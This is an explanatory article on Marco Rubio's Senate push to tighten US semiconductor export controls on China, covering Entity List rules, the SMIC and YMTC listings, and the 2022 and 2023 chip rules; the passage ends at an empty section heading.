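# Marco Rubio's advocacy in the Senate for semiconductor export controls on China

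## How US chip export controls work, and Rubio's case for tightening them

Marco Rubio, a Republican, represented Florida in the US Senate from January 2011 until January 2025, when he became Secretary of State. From 2020 he pressed first the Trump and then the Biden administration to tighten export controls on semiconductors, and the machines and software for making them, sold to China. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods to certain countries or buyers.

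Much of Rubio's standing on the subject came from the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies and has access to their classified reporting. He became its acting chairman on 18 May 2020, according to the Office of Senator Mitch McConnell's *McConnell Selects Senator Marco Rubio as Acting Intelligence Committee Chairman* (2020). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, became chairman in February 2021, and Rubio served as vice chairman until January 2025. Rubio also sat on the Foreign Relations Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020) lists him at the time as chairman of the Foreign Relations subcommittee on human rights and co-chair of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The Banking Committee, not Intelligence or Foreign Relations, writes export-control law in the Senate.

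### From product to licence

Chips and chipmaking tools count as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated control of dual-use exports to the executive branch, most recently through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules and decides licence applications.

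The seller first classifies the product by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of dual-use items that gives each entry a number and the reasons it is controlled. The number and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence, so the same chip may need one for China but not for Canada. A product that isn't on the list usually needs no licence, unless the intended use or the buyer triggers a separate rule.

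Where the rules require a licence, the seller applies to BIS. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the bureau has nine days to check the classification and either return an application that needs no licence, decide the case or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a missing recommendation as no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, but some steps, such as a check on the foreign buyer by US officials, don't count toward it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that limited consultation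 and trouble sharing information were compromising the integrity of these reviews.

Officials reviewing a licence application consider the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, according to BIS. For many kinds of sale, BIS has also announced a review policy in advance. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, and under a policy of denial, it refuses outright. Much of the argument about China concerned these policies, because a licence requirement may stop very little trade if the review policy is lenient.

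### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Companies need a licence to send specified US goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. According to BIS, the list names organisations that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry lists the goods that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications.

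In a hypothetical case, an American company sells vacuum pumps that are not on the Commerce Control List, and it ships them to a Chinese chipmaker without a licence. The government then adds the chipmaker to the Entity List, with an entry that covers every item under US jurisdiction and sets a presumption of denial. The company now needs a licence to ship more pumps, and BIS will probably refuse it. If the entry had covered only the most advanced equipment, the company could have kept shipping pumps without a licence, even though the chipmaker was on the Entity List. Rubio complained about this kind of narrow entry in the case of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

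Even a broad Entity List entry does not block all sales to a company. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Rubio Demands Transparency from Biden Administration on Reported Huawei Waiver*, Rubio criticized the Commerce Department's reported approval of chip sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the car-parts business of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that was on the list at the time.

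The pump in the example left from the United States. Most advanced chips do not, and for them the government relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Suppose that a chip factory in Taiwan takes an order from a listed Chinese phone maker. The seller is Taiwanese and the chip never comes near America. The version of the rule that applies to the Entity List, set out in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), turns on two conditions:

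- The chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product.
- The seller knows that the chip will go into something the listed company makes, buys or orders, or that the company is a party to the deal.

If the factory uses American machines of the specified kinds, it meets both conditions and needs a licence from BIS. This version of the rule applies only to companies whose Entity List entry is marked "footnote 1", so an unmarked company on the list can still buy foreign-made chips that a marked company could not. The Commerce Department built the rule around Huawei in 2020 after concluding that the company was getting round its listing by having chips made abroad, according to the department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. BIS usually reviews licence applications involving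 marked companies with a presumption of denial, but it reviews those for telecoms equipment below the 5G level case by case.

### What a senator could do about it

The End-User Review Committee, on which Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury sit, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority of its members can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove or amend an entry. Members of Congress cannot add companies themselves, but they can write to the Secretary of Commerce, question witnesses at hearings, and introduce bills that would bind the department, as Rubio did with the DENIAL Act on export licences.

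Before the chip disputes began, Rubio had backed two measures to stop a president of his own party from trading away restrictions on Chinese companies. In 2018, President Trump moved to let the Chinese telecoms company ZTE buy American goods again after sanctions violations. Rubio cosponsored an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have reimposed the restrictions, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*. The Senate passed it. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed it, Lincoln Daily News reported, and Rubio voted against the annual defence bill for the first time in his career, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill*. A year later he joined Mitt Romney and Susan Collins in introducing a bill to keep Huawei on the Entity List until the Secretary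 of Commerce certified that it no longer posed a threat, according to Vote Smart's *Rubio, Romney, Collins Introduce Bill to Protect US from China's Huawei Threat* (2019).

### The argument Rubio made with Warner

Rubio's general case for tighter controls is clearest in his work with Warner. On 11 May 2022 the two held an open hearing, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Countering the People’s Republic of China’s Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022). In his opening statement Rubio said that China meant to displace the United States as the world's leading economic, technical and military power, and that American companies had helped it for short-term profit. He used part of his question time to discuss a report that Apple might buy memory chips from a Chinese company with military ties, which a witness identified as YMTC.

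Nine months after the hearing, Warner and Rubio (2023) followed up with a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Writing on 9 February 2023, four months after the department's sweeping chip rule, they argued that American technology, investment and talent were still supporting China's military despite "recent restrictions". They urged her to use her existing powers immediately and more broadly.

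Their reasoning starts from military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. In a companion letter to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, Warner and Rubio (2023) wrote that the policy targets American technology and research partnerships for military development, through lawful channels as well as theft. Officials judging an export license application rely heavily on who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the goods for. If the Chinese state can pass a civilian company's technology to the military, even honest answers at the time of sale give little assurance about where the technology will end up. US officials also cannot easily check how the goods are used after the sale. Nazak Nikakhtar, who had run export controls at Commerce in an acting capacity, told the 2022 hearing that China had long restricted such end-use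 checks.

The senators did not prove much of this in the letters. They introduced the point about fusion with "It is widely known" and gave no example of a licensed civilian chip being found in a weapon. Nikakhtar had come closer to giving an example when she told the committee that transfers of US technology had helped China develop hypersonic weapons, though she gave no details in her opening remarks.

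The case for tighter controls was also economic. The letters refer to China "displacing" the United States, but the explanation of how this happens comes from James Mulvenon, a China analyst who also testified at the hearing. In his account, Chinese ministries choose and subsidise national champions, and regulators steer foreign companies into joint ventures with them. The champions absorb the technology, push the foreign companies out of the Chinese market and then compete with them worldwide. On this view, a sale that looks profitable today helps a Chinese competitor replace the seller. This argument is as much about commerce as defence, and it would justify controls on a far wider range of goods than a strictly military test would.

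Two figures cited at the hearing supported the complaint that Commerce was underusing its powers, but neither shows how often BIS approved a sensitive sale to a worrying buyer, which would be more useful to know. Senator Collins said that only $500 million of the $107 billion in exports to China in 2019 had needed a licence. That total includes farm produce and many other goods with no military value. Nikakhtar added that in 2018 or 2019 the government had either granted 99.1% of licence applications or returned them without action. A returned application is not an approval, because BIS sends applications back when the goods need no licence or the paperwork is deficient.

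The senators' letter to Raimondo made seven requests, with answers due by 1 March 2023. They wanted approval statistics for Chinese companies on the Entity List over the previous 48 months, and the names of any whose applications BIS judged case by case or with a presumption of approval, instead of a presumption of denial. They also asked how many end-use checks Commerce had carried out in China over the same period, and which emerging technologies in five critical sectors remained uncontrolled. Other requests concerned the exemption for fundamental research, Commerce's powers over technology supply chains, and the sale to Chinese companies of inputs for artificial intelligence, including cloud computing. The letter does not mention any specific chip, company or technical threshold. Its purpose was to make Commerce's record public so that the senators could debate it.

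A year later, on 28 February, Warner and Rubio (2024) wrote to Raimondo again, complaining that they had "yet to receive a reply" and that her department "has not sufficiently used its existing tools". Most of the new letter was about biotechnology, for which the senators held up the semiconductor controls as a model. This suggests that by then they objected less to the design of the chip controls than to their scope.

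A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. The senators asked early on why such cloud computing was not restricted, though they did not propose the rule that BIS later issued. That rule came only in November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

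### The case for a small yard

The Biden administration defended its approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. In July 2023 remarks quoted in Fortune's *China export controls on chip metals self-defeating, says Jake Sullivan* (2023), the National Security Advisor said the government wanted only to restrict technology with national security implications, not to end trade with China. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reports an October 2024 speech in which he said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals, and that the administration was not looking to expand the yard "needlessly".

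Sullivan also acknowledged that Chinese policies tie the country's industrial champions to its security establishment, and called the problem "a difficult conundrum", according to Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023). Both camps therefore accepted that a civilian label proved little, but they differed over how many technologies to control as a result and how readily BIS should grant licences for the rest.

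Chip companies objected on other grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) called China the world's largest commercial market for commodity semiconductors and warned that broad, ambiguous and sometimes unilateral restrictions would make American companies less competitive. Chipmakers fund research largely from current sales, so losing a market can mean losing their technical lead as well as revenue. The association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls*, issued in October 2023, added that such controls may bring no security benefit because they "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". Outside the industry, the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* similarly recommends restricting a narrower, more clearly defined set of technologies and putting more effort into keeping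 America's advantages in software and research.

Nikakhtar replied at the hearing that companies could win back the lost revenue by investing at home and in allied countries. Rubio replied more bluntly that companies wanting access to the Chinese market ended up advocating for China's position in Washington. That may explain an industry group's stance, but it does not settle whether foreign rivals would take the business.

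The industry's objection that foreign suppliers would replace US sales is stronger for some products than for others. It loses much of its force where a foreign factory depends on American machines, because the foreign direct product rule lets the US government block that factory's sales too. But if a foreign supplier can do without American technology, a US control on its own mainly moves the order to someone else. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about export controls generally, and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University testified to senators in 2022 that coordination with allies was essential to slowing China down.

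## The calls to blacklist SMIC and YMTC

Rubio pressed the Commerce Department hardest over two Chinese chipmakers, SMIC and YMTC. SMIC makes processors and other chips to its customers' designs. The department had already put it on the Entity List when Rubio first wrote, so he argued about the terms of the listing. YMTC, which makes memory chips, was not on the list, and Rubio was one of several lawmakers who wanted it added.

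### What "uniquely required" meant

On 18 December 2020, the Department of Commerce announced the listing of SMIC and 76 other companies, institutions and people. It based SMIC's listing on China's military-civil fusion policy and on evidence that the company had dealings with suspect organisations in the country's defence industry. One official told reporters there was "hard evidence" of SMIC's customers using its chips to support the armed forces, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC did not comment on the listing, but in September it had said that it had no relationship with the Chinese military and made chips only for civilian and commercial use. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of oppressing foreign companies.

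BIS set a presumption of denial for most of the 77. For SMIC, it limited that presumption to items "uniquely required" to make chips at process nodes of 10 nanometres or below. A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. BIS would review everything else SMIC wanted from American suppliers case by case. A Commerce official defended these terms, calling the threshold a "forward-looking technology redline" and saying that SMIC mostly made older kinds of chip and would "certainly" need an American tool to reach 10 nanometres.

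BIS did not define "uniquely required" or list the items it had in mind, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* pointed out. *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), by the law firm Orrick, concluded that the phrase most reasonably covered only tools that could make chips at 10 nanometres or below but not at larger nodes. According to Orrick, a senior BIS official gave companies conflicting guidance, saying once that a tool usable both above and below 10 nanometres would escape the presumption of denial, and another time that the phrase included such tools.

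Three days after the announcement, Rubio and Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. They called the terms "utterly ineffective" and said BIS had acted "for show and parochial commercial interests" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020). They wanted the department to raise the threshold to 16 nanometres and replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing".

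The change in wording would have mattered a great deal for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Chipmakers use them for many older products, but they can also produce chips down to 7 nanometres, according to KrASIA's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC inks deal worth USD 1.2 billion with ASML*. Suppose SMIC orders a DUV machine that falls under US jurisdiction for a plant that makes 28-nanometre chips.

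Under the department's wording, the machine is not uniquely required for advanced chips, because it also makes 28-nanometre ones. BIS therefore reviews the application case by case and may well approve it. SMIC could later use the machine for 7-nanometre chips, with only the licence conditions and the threat of enforcement to stop it. Under the wording that Rubio and McCaul proposed, because the machine can make 16-nanometre chips, BIS presumes denial whatever SMIC plans to do with it. Officials would no longer have to rely on the buyer's stated plans, and Rubio saw that reliance as the weakness in any licence for a Chinese company. However, the seller loses the order even if SMIC would have used the machine only for 28-nanometre chips.

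Rubio and McCaul cited public comments by Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, to show how little the original terms would stop. They wrote that nearly 95 percent of the tools SMIC needed for chips below 10 nanometres could be reused from older generations. They gave no reference, and the most likely source supports a narrower claim. TSMC said in the *Market/Business Summary* of its annual report for 2016 that more than 95 percent of its 7-nanometre tools were compatible with its 10-nanometre process. Both nodes fall on the restricted side of BIS's line, so the figure does not show how many tools also work at 14 or 28 nanometres.

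Rubio and McCaul's broader point was still sound. DUV machines can make both older chips and the advanced ones Commerce had targeted, and SMIC later used them to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. Rubio and McCaul also cited SMIC's statement that the listing would not materially harm its short-term operations, but this is weaker evidence because SMIC did not yet make the chips Commerce had targeted.

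### ASML and the demand for wider controls

The example assumed that the machine was under US jurisdiction. ASML, the leading maker of DUV machines, is Dutch, and US rules apply to foreign-made equipment only if it contains enough US content or falls under a foreign direct product rule. Rubio and McCaul expected suppliers to rearrange their production to avoid meeting either condition. They asked Ross to apply the lesson of Huawei to SMIC and extend the foreign direct product rule to any chipmaking equipment built with or containing American technology.

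In March 2021, ASML (2021) disclosed that it had extended an agreement to supply SMIC with DUV machines until the end of that year. SMIC had placed orders worth $1.2 billion under the agreement in the previous 12 months. On 18 March, Rubio and McCaul wrote to the new Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2021). They asked her to persuade the Dutch government to block the sales, and asked her to seek a common policy with allies on DUV and the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines. They also repeated their December demands and asked to see every licensing decision on SMIC.

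Rubio and McCaul acknowledged that DUV tools had been free of multilateral control since 2014, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on dual-use goods, removed them from its list. But they wrote that only one company besides ASML could supply such sophisticated machines. With so few suppliers, a handful of governments could in principle cut SMIC off. In support, the two lawmakers cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent federal body that had just recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China such equipment.

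A ban on DUV sales would have affected much more than advanced chips. SMIC planned to invest $4.3 billion in 2021, mostly to expand its capacity at older nodes, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Commerce had chosen to review this older-node business case by case.

A year later, Rubio and McCaul sought to restrict that business too. In their letter of 17 March 2022 (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2022), they conceded that the listing was hampering SMIC's work on the most advanced chips, but objected that it had "little to no effect on its overall production capability". They asked for an outright policy of denial for items capable of producing chips at 16 nanometres and a presumption of denial for everything else under US jurisdiction. They put DUV machines in the presumption group, although any that could make 16-nanometre chips would seem to belong under outright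 denial. They also wanted monthly reports of licensing decisions for as long as SMIC stayed on the list.

Rubio and McCaul cited SMIC's 39 percent sales growth in 2021, its fastest since 2010, as evidence that the policy was failing. Their source was a Reuters article whose web address links the record revenue to a global chip shortage. The figure shows that SMIC's existing business was thriving, which BIS had not tried to prevent. It counts as a failure only if the purpose was to hold back the whole company. By 2022 that was part of the purpose, as Rubio and McCaul wrote that stronger controls would "weaken a malign CCP competitor". They also warned that SMIC might divert technology to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but gave no example of it doing so. Their concern about enforcement was better supported, since BIS had only two export control officers in China.

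### How much of the SMIC proposal became policy

The October 2022 chip rule adopted a threshold of 16/14 nanometres for processors and similar chips, and it applied to plants throughout China, not only SMIC's. Exporters needed a licence if they knew that their equipment would go to a plant producing advanced chips, regardless of what the equipment itself could do. The DUV machine in the example, bound for a plant that made nothing more advanced than 28 nanometres, would not have needed a licence under this requirement.

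The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and added some older models a year later. This was less than the complete block on sales to SMIC that Rubio and McCaul had wanted, but it let the government refuse many of those sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to their 2022 proposal in its December 2024 rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*. The rule set a presumption of denial for licence applications to supply SMIC with any item under US jurisdiction, except that equipment for making 200-millimetre wafers in a 200-millimetre plant still gets case-by-case review. These wafers are smaller than the ones used for advanced chips, so the exception protects some of SMIC's older production. BIS applied a presumption of denial without that exception to three SMIC subsidiaries in Beijing and southern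 China. It also tightened the policy for seven other SMIC entries and added an SMIC research company in Shanghai to the list.

BIS also created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and applied it to SMIC and several of its subsidiaries, four years after Rubio and McCaul first asked for one. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) explains that the rule does not generally cover shipments from a group of countries that can control such equipment themselves. The group includes the Netherlands and Japan, so whether ASML can ship a machine from the Netherlands still depends mainly on Dutch law. In December 2020, Rubio and McCaul wanted to stop SMIC from buying equipment "from any location in world". By 2022, they were asking for American action where trading partners lacked "clear, substantially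 similar rules". An exemption for allies is consistent with that request as long as the allied rules really are similar.

The monthly reports do not seem to have materialised, because Rubio was still asking Commerce for basic licensing figures in February 2023.

### The case against YMTC

YMTC, founded in Wuhan in 2016, makes NAND memory, the storage chips in phones, computers and data centres. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and McCaul called for its listing before Rubio did, in a July 2021 letter reproduced in *Hagerty, McCaul Urge Raimondo to Include the CCP's YMTC* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2021). They argued that export controls would work well against YMTC because no Chinese or other foreign supplier could match the American equipment it used to etch, inspect and clean its chips.

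Rubio took up the issue eight months later, after reports that Apple might buy YMTC's memory for iPhones. In a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 31 March 2022, he said that Commerce should list YMTC immediately and warned that Apple was taking a financial risk by relying on a supplier that any administration might blacklist (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2022).

On 28 July he made the request to Raimondo directly, along with Senators Hagerty, John Cornyn, Mark Warner, Chuck Schumer, James Risch and Mike Crapo. In September, Apple publicly acknowledged that it was considering YMTC's chips. Warner and Rubio, joined by Schumer and Cornyn, then asked the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, for a public report on the company, according to *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2022).

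The three letters cite YMTC's military ties, its supplies to Huawei and its subsidised prices. Rubio put the military ties first when he wrote to Cook, alleging "extensive links" to the People's Liberation Army. Most of his evidence concerned companies related to YMTC. YMTC's parent was Tsinghua Unigroup, whose parent, Tsinghua Holdings, controlled companies that supplied the army. Citing a Forbes article, he also mentioned reports that YMTC's leaders were affiliated with China's military modernisation programme. He did not identify any YMTC chip in a military system. The joint letters were more cautious. In July the senators wrote that YMTC "appears to be part of" China's fusion strategy, and in September that its parent "allegedly supplies" the military. YMTC denies military ties. The Defense Department later designated it a Chinese military company, which gave the accusation official backing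 it had lacked in 2022.

In July, the senators cited the Financial Times and wrote that YMTC was weakening American sanctions by supplying NAND to Huawei. The September letter cited April reports that YMTC "may have breached" the foreign direct product rule by doing so. The rule could apply to those chips because YMTC depended on American equipment. The senators presented no proof of a violation and asked Haines to look into it.

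The senators took their figure for YMTC's subsidies, about $24 billion in state support, from a White House supply-chain review of June 2021, which called the company China's "national champion memory chip producer". Rubio told Cook that the same review warned that YMTC might be able to make 200,000 wafers a month by 2022, more than twice Intel's NAND capacity at the time. The senators feared that YMTC would sell below cost until its competitors left the market, as they said Chinese companies had done in steel and solar panels. Rubio linked this to defence, arguing that the United States would lose chip suppliers it could trust. However, an argument about market share fits the Entity List's criteria less naturally than one about Huawei or the army.

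### The listing and Apple's retreat

On 7 October 2022, BIS placed YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its Unverified List because it could not complete satisfactory checks on them. This list is milder than the Entity List. Companies selling to a listed organisation can no longer use licence exceptions and must get a written statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022).

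The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved YMTC to the Entity List in December, along with its Japanese subsidiary. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) set a presumption of denial for licences covering every item under US jurisdiction. YMTC thus immediately received the broad treatment that SMIC would not receive for another two years. The same rule applied a foreign direct product rule to 21 Chinese organisations connected with artificial intelligence chips, but not to YMTC.

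The official reason for listing YMTC was the risk that it would divert goods to companies already on the list, including Huawei and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. BIS did not mention subsidies or prices, or accuse YMTC of supporting China's military modernisation, although it gave that reason for 30 other organisations on the same day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). The government publicly endorsed only one of the senators' three grounds, the one about Huawei, and did not find that YMTC had diverted any goods.

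Apple dropped the idea of using YMTC's memory in 2022 after scrutiny from Congress, according to press reports cited in a later letter from seven senators (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, 2026). YMTC's Entity List entry would not by itself have made the purchase illegal, because the list restricts sales to a company, not purchases from it. But the listing did make YMTC a less dependable supplier, because the company could no longer count on American equipment and parts. Political pressure and commercial caution both gave Apple reason to avoid YMTC, and it is hard to say how much Rubio's letter to Cook contributed.

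### The forecast for 2026

In their July 2022 letter, the seven senators predicted that YMTC's pursuit of market share would push margins across the memory industry down to minus 38 percent by 2026 (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2022). They also predicted that its overproduction would wipe out more than $100 billion of industry revenue by the same year, and that competitors outside China would have to merge or leave the market.

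The senators attributed the margin forecast to "independent analysts", but both figures appear to come from one firm, the French consultancy Yole. Their footnote for the margins leads to a brochure on Yole's website. For the lost revenue, they cited a February 2021 paper by James Mulvenon, the China analyst who had testified to Rubio's committee, but Senator Bill Hagerty's office traced a nearly identical figure of $101 billion to an October 2020 Yole study. Hagerty and McCaul said YMTC's market share could grow from 1 percent to 17 percent by 2026. The revenue estimate was thus almost two years old when the seven senators used it, and it depended on YMTC expanding very fast.

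In 2026, memory was in short supply worldwide. Schumer and his colleagues wrote that July that the shortage had made CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, profitable after years of heavy losses. CXMT had recently raised its prices and in some cases charged more than its international competitors. American memory production was in its largest expansion in a generation. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of a computer, so its prices are not direct evidence about NAND, but a general shortage is far from the glut the senators had expected.

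The forecast may still have been right about what an unrestricted YMTC would have done. The October 2022 rule limited equipment for plants making its more advanced NAND, and the Entity List then cut the company off from most American suppliers. Supporters of the listing can argue that it prevented the damage. But demand for memory from the artificial intelligence industry also rose enormously and could have absorbed a lot of extra Chinese supply, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome in 2026 which explanation is right.

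The shortage has also revived the argument over Apple. On 29 July 2026, Schumer, Crapo, Risch and four other senators wrote to Cook about reports that Apple was testing CXMT's memory for devices sold in China and lobbying for permission to use Chinese chips more widely. They asked Apple to commit to keeping CXMT's and YMTC's memory out of all its products. Congress has barred federal agencies, starting in December 2027, from buying products that contain either company's chips, but the ban does not cover ordinary consumers. The senators again warned that subsidised Chinese producers drive prices below market levels and force competitors out. That charge was awkward because CXMT's prices were sometimes higher than its rivals', and the senators relied more on the danger of depending on a supplier that Beijing could control.

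## Rubio's response to the October 2022 and October 2023 rules

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a rule that applied to all of China, whereas the SMIC and YMTC listings had each targeted one company. It covered advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, and the work Americans could do for advanced Chinese chip factories. In two letters to Raimondo the following year, Rubio treated the rule as a step in the right direction that left companies too many ways around it.

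### What the October 2022 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence to send China any chip that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications. Nvidia and other American designers have their AI chips made in Taiwan, so BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule to bring such chips under US control. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

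The rule added some advanced chipmaking equipment to the Commerce Control List. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction going to advanced chip plants, including SMIC's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives thresholds of 18 nanometres or less for DRAM and 128 layers or more for NAND, in addition to the 16/14-nanometre threshold for processors. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to plants owned by Chinese companies and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

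The most unusual part was the restriction on "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment was foreign and outside US jurisdiction. Earlier controls of this kind had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a prohibited use, such as a missile programme. BIS reasoned that military-civil fusion made this hard to know, so it required a licence even from those who could not tell what the chips were for.

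In a letter of 30 May 2023, Rubio called the rule "a step forward" that BIS should strengthen, finalise and vigorously enforce (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2023). He was less positive in a second letter on 28 June, in which he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote that the rule "at best, was a step in the right direction" (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2023).

### The chip Nvidia redesigned for China

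Rubio's first complaint was that Nvidia was making downgraded chips for China to "skirt the rule". He conceded that Chinese users lost time and money by using these chips. But he wrote that the chips were still better than anything made in China, and that buyers were reportedly bundling them together to get the computing power they needed.

The 2022 rule made this possible because a chip needed a licence only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second in total and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip, met both conditions and needed a licence. Its links run at 600 gigabytes a second, and it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

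Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering China the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or virtually unchanged. The A800 kept the A100's score of 4,992, but its links were too slow for this control to require a licence. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

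The slower links did make the A800 worse for training large AI models, because developers divide that work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. An industry analyst quoted by Lee called the A800 a clear step down for that purpose, though he also described it as "a repackaged A100". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to share Rubio's view of how much this mattered. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one of three rules released on 17 October 2023, it wrote that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

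The 2023 rule dropped the link condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. This brought the A800 under the controls. BIS also added a second test to deal with bundling. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the new rules, lists the A100 with an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04.

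If Nvidia had responded by cutting the A100 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could have combined two to recover most of the original power. But halving the area along with the score would have left the density at 6.04, so each half would still have needed a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, a designer has to make a chip that is weak for its size, which makes it more expensive to reach the same total power.

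BIS created a middle tier below these limits. It covers data-centre chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller must notify BIS before shipping one to China, and the government has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | Score | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
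|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 600 | 2,496 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Rhodium Group took the new thresholds as a signal to designers not to bother making a high-performance chip for China. Nvidia still made another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which scored just under 2,400 and had a density below 3.2, so it fell outside even the middle tier. BIS had fixed the specific problem Rubio identified, but designers can aim just below any numerical limit.

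The update went beyond Rubio's complaint in one respect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there, because Chinese firms had been buying through foreign subsidiaries. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to discourage resale. It did not restrict cloud computing, which Rubio and Warner had asked about in February. BIS acknowledged the gap and invited comments on how to close it.

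Rubio's opinion of the October 2023 update has to be inferred from his later letters. He came closest to assessing it in a February 2024 letter, in which he and Warner held up the semiconductor controls as a model for biotechnology but still complained that Commerce underused its powers. McCaul, his partner in the SMIC campaign, said on the day of the update that the new rules "move the ball forward", in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), but he spoke only for himself.

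### The dispute over lobbying

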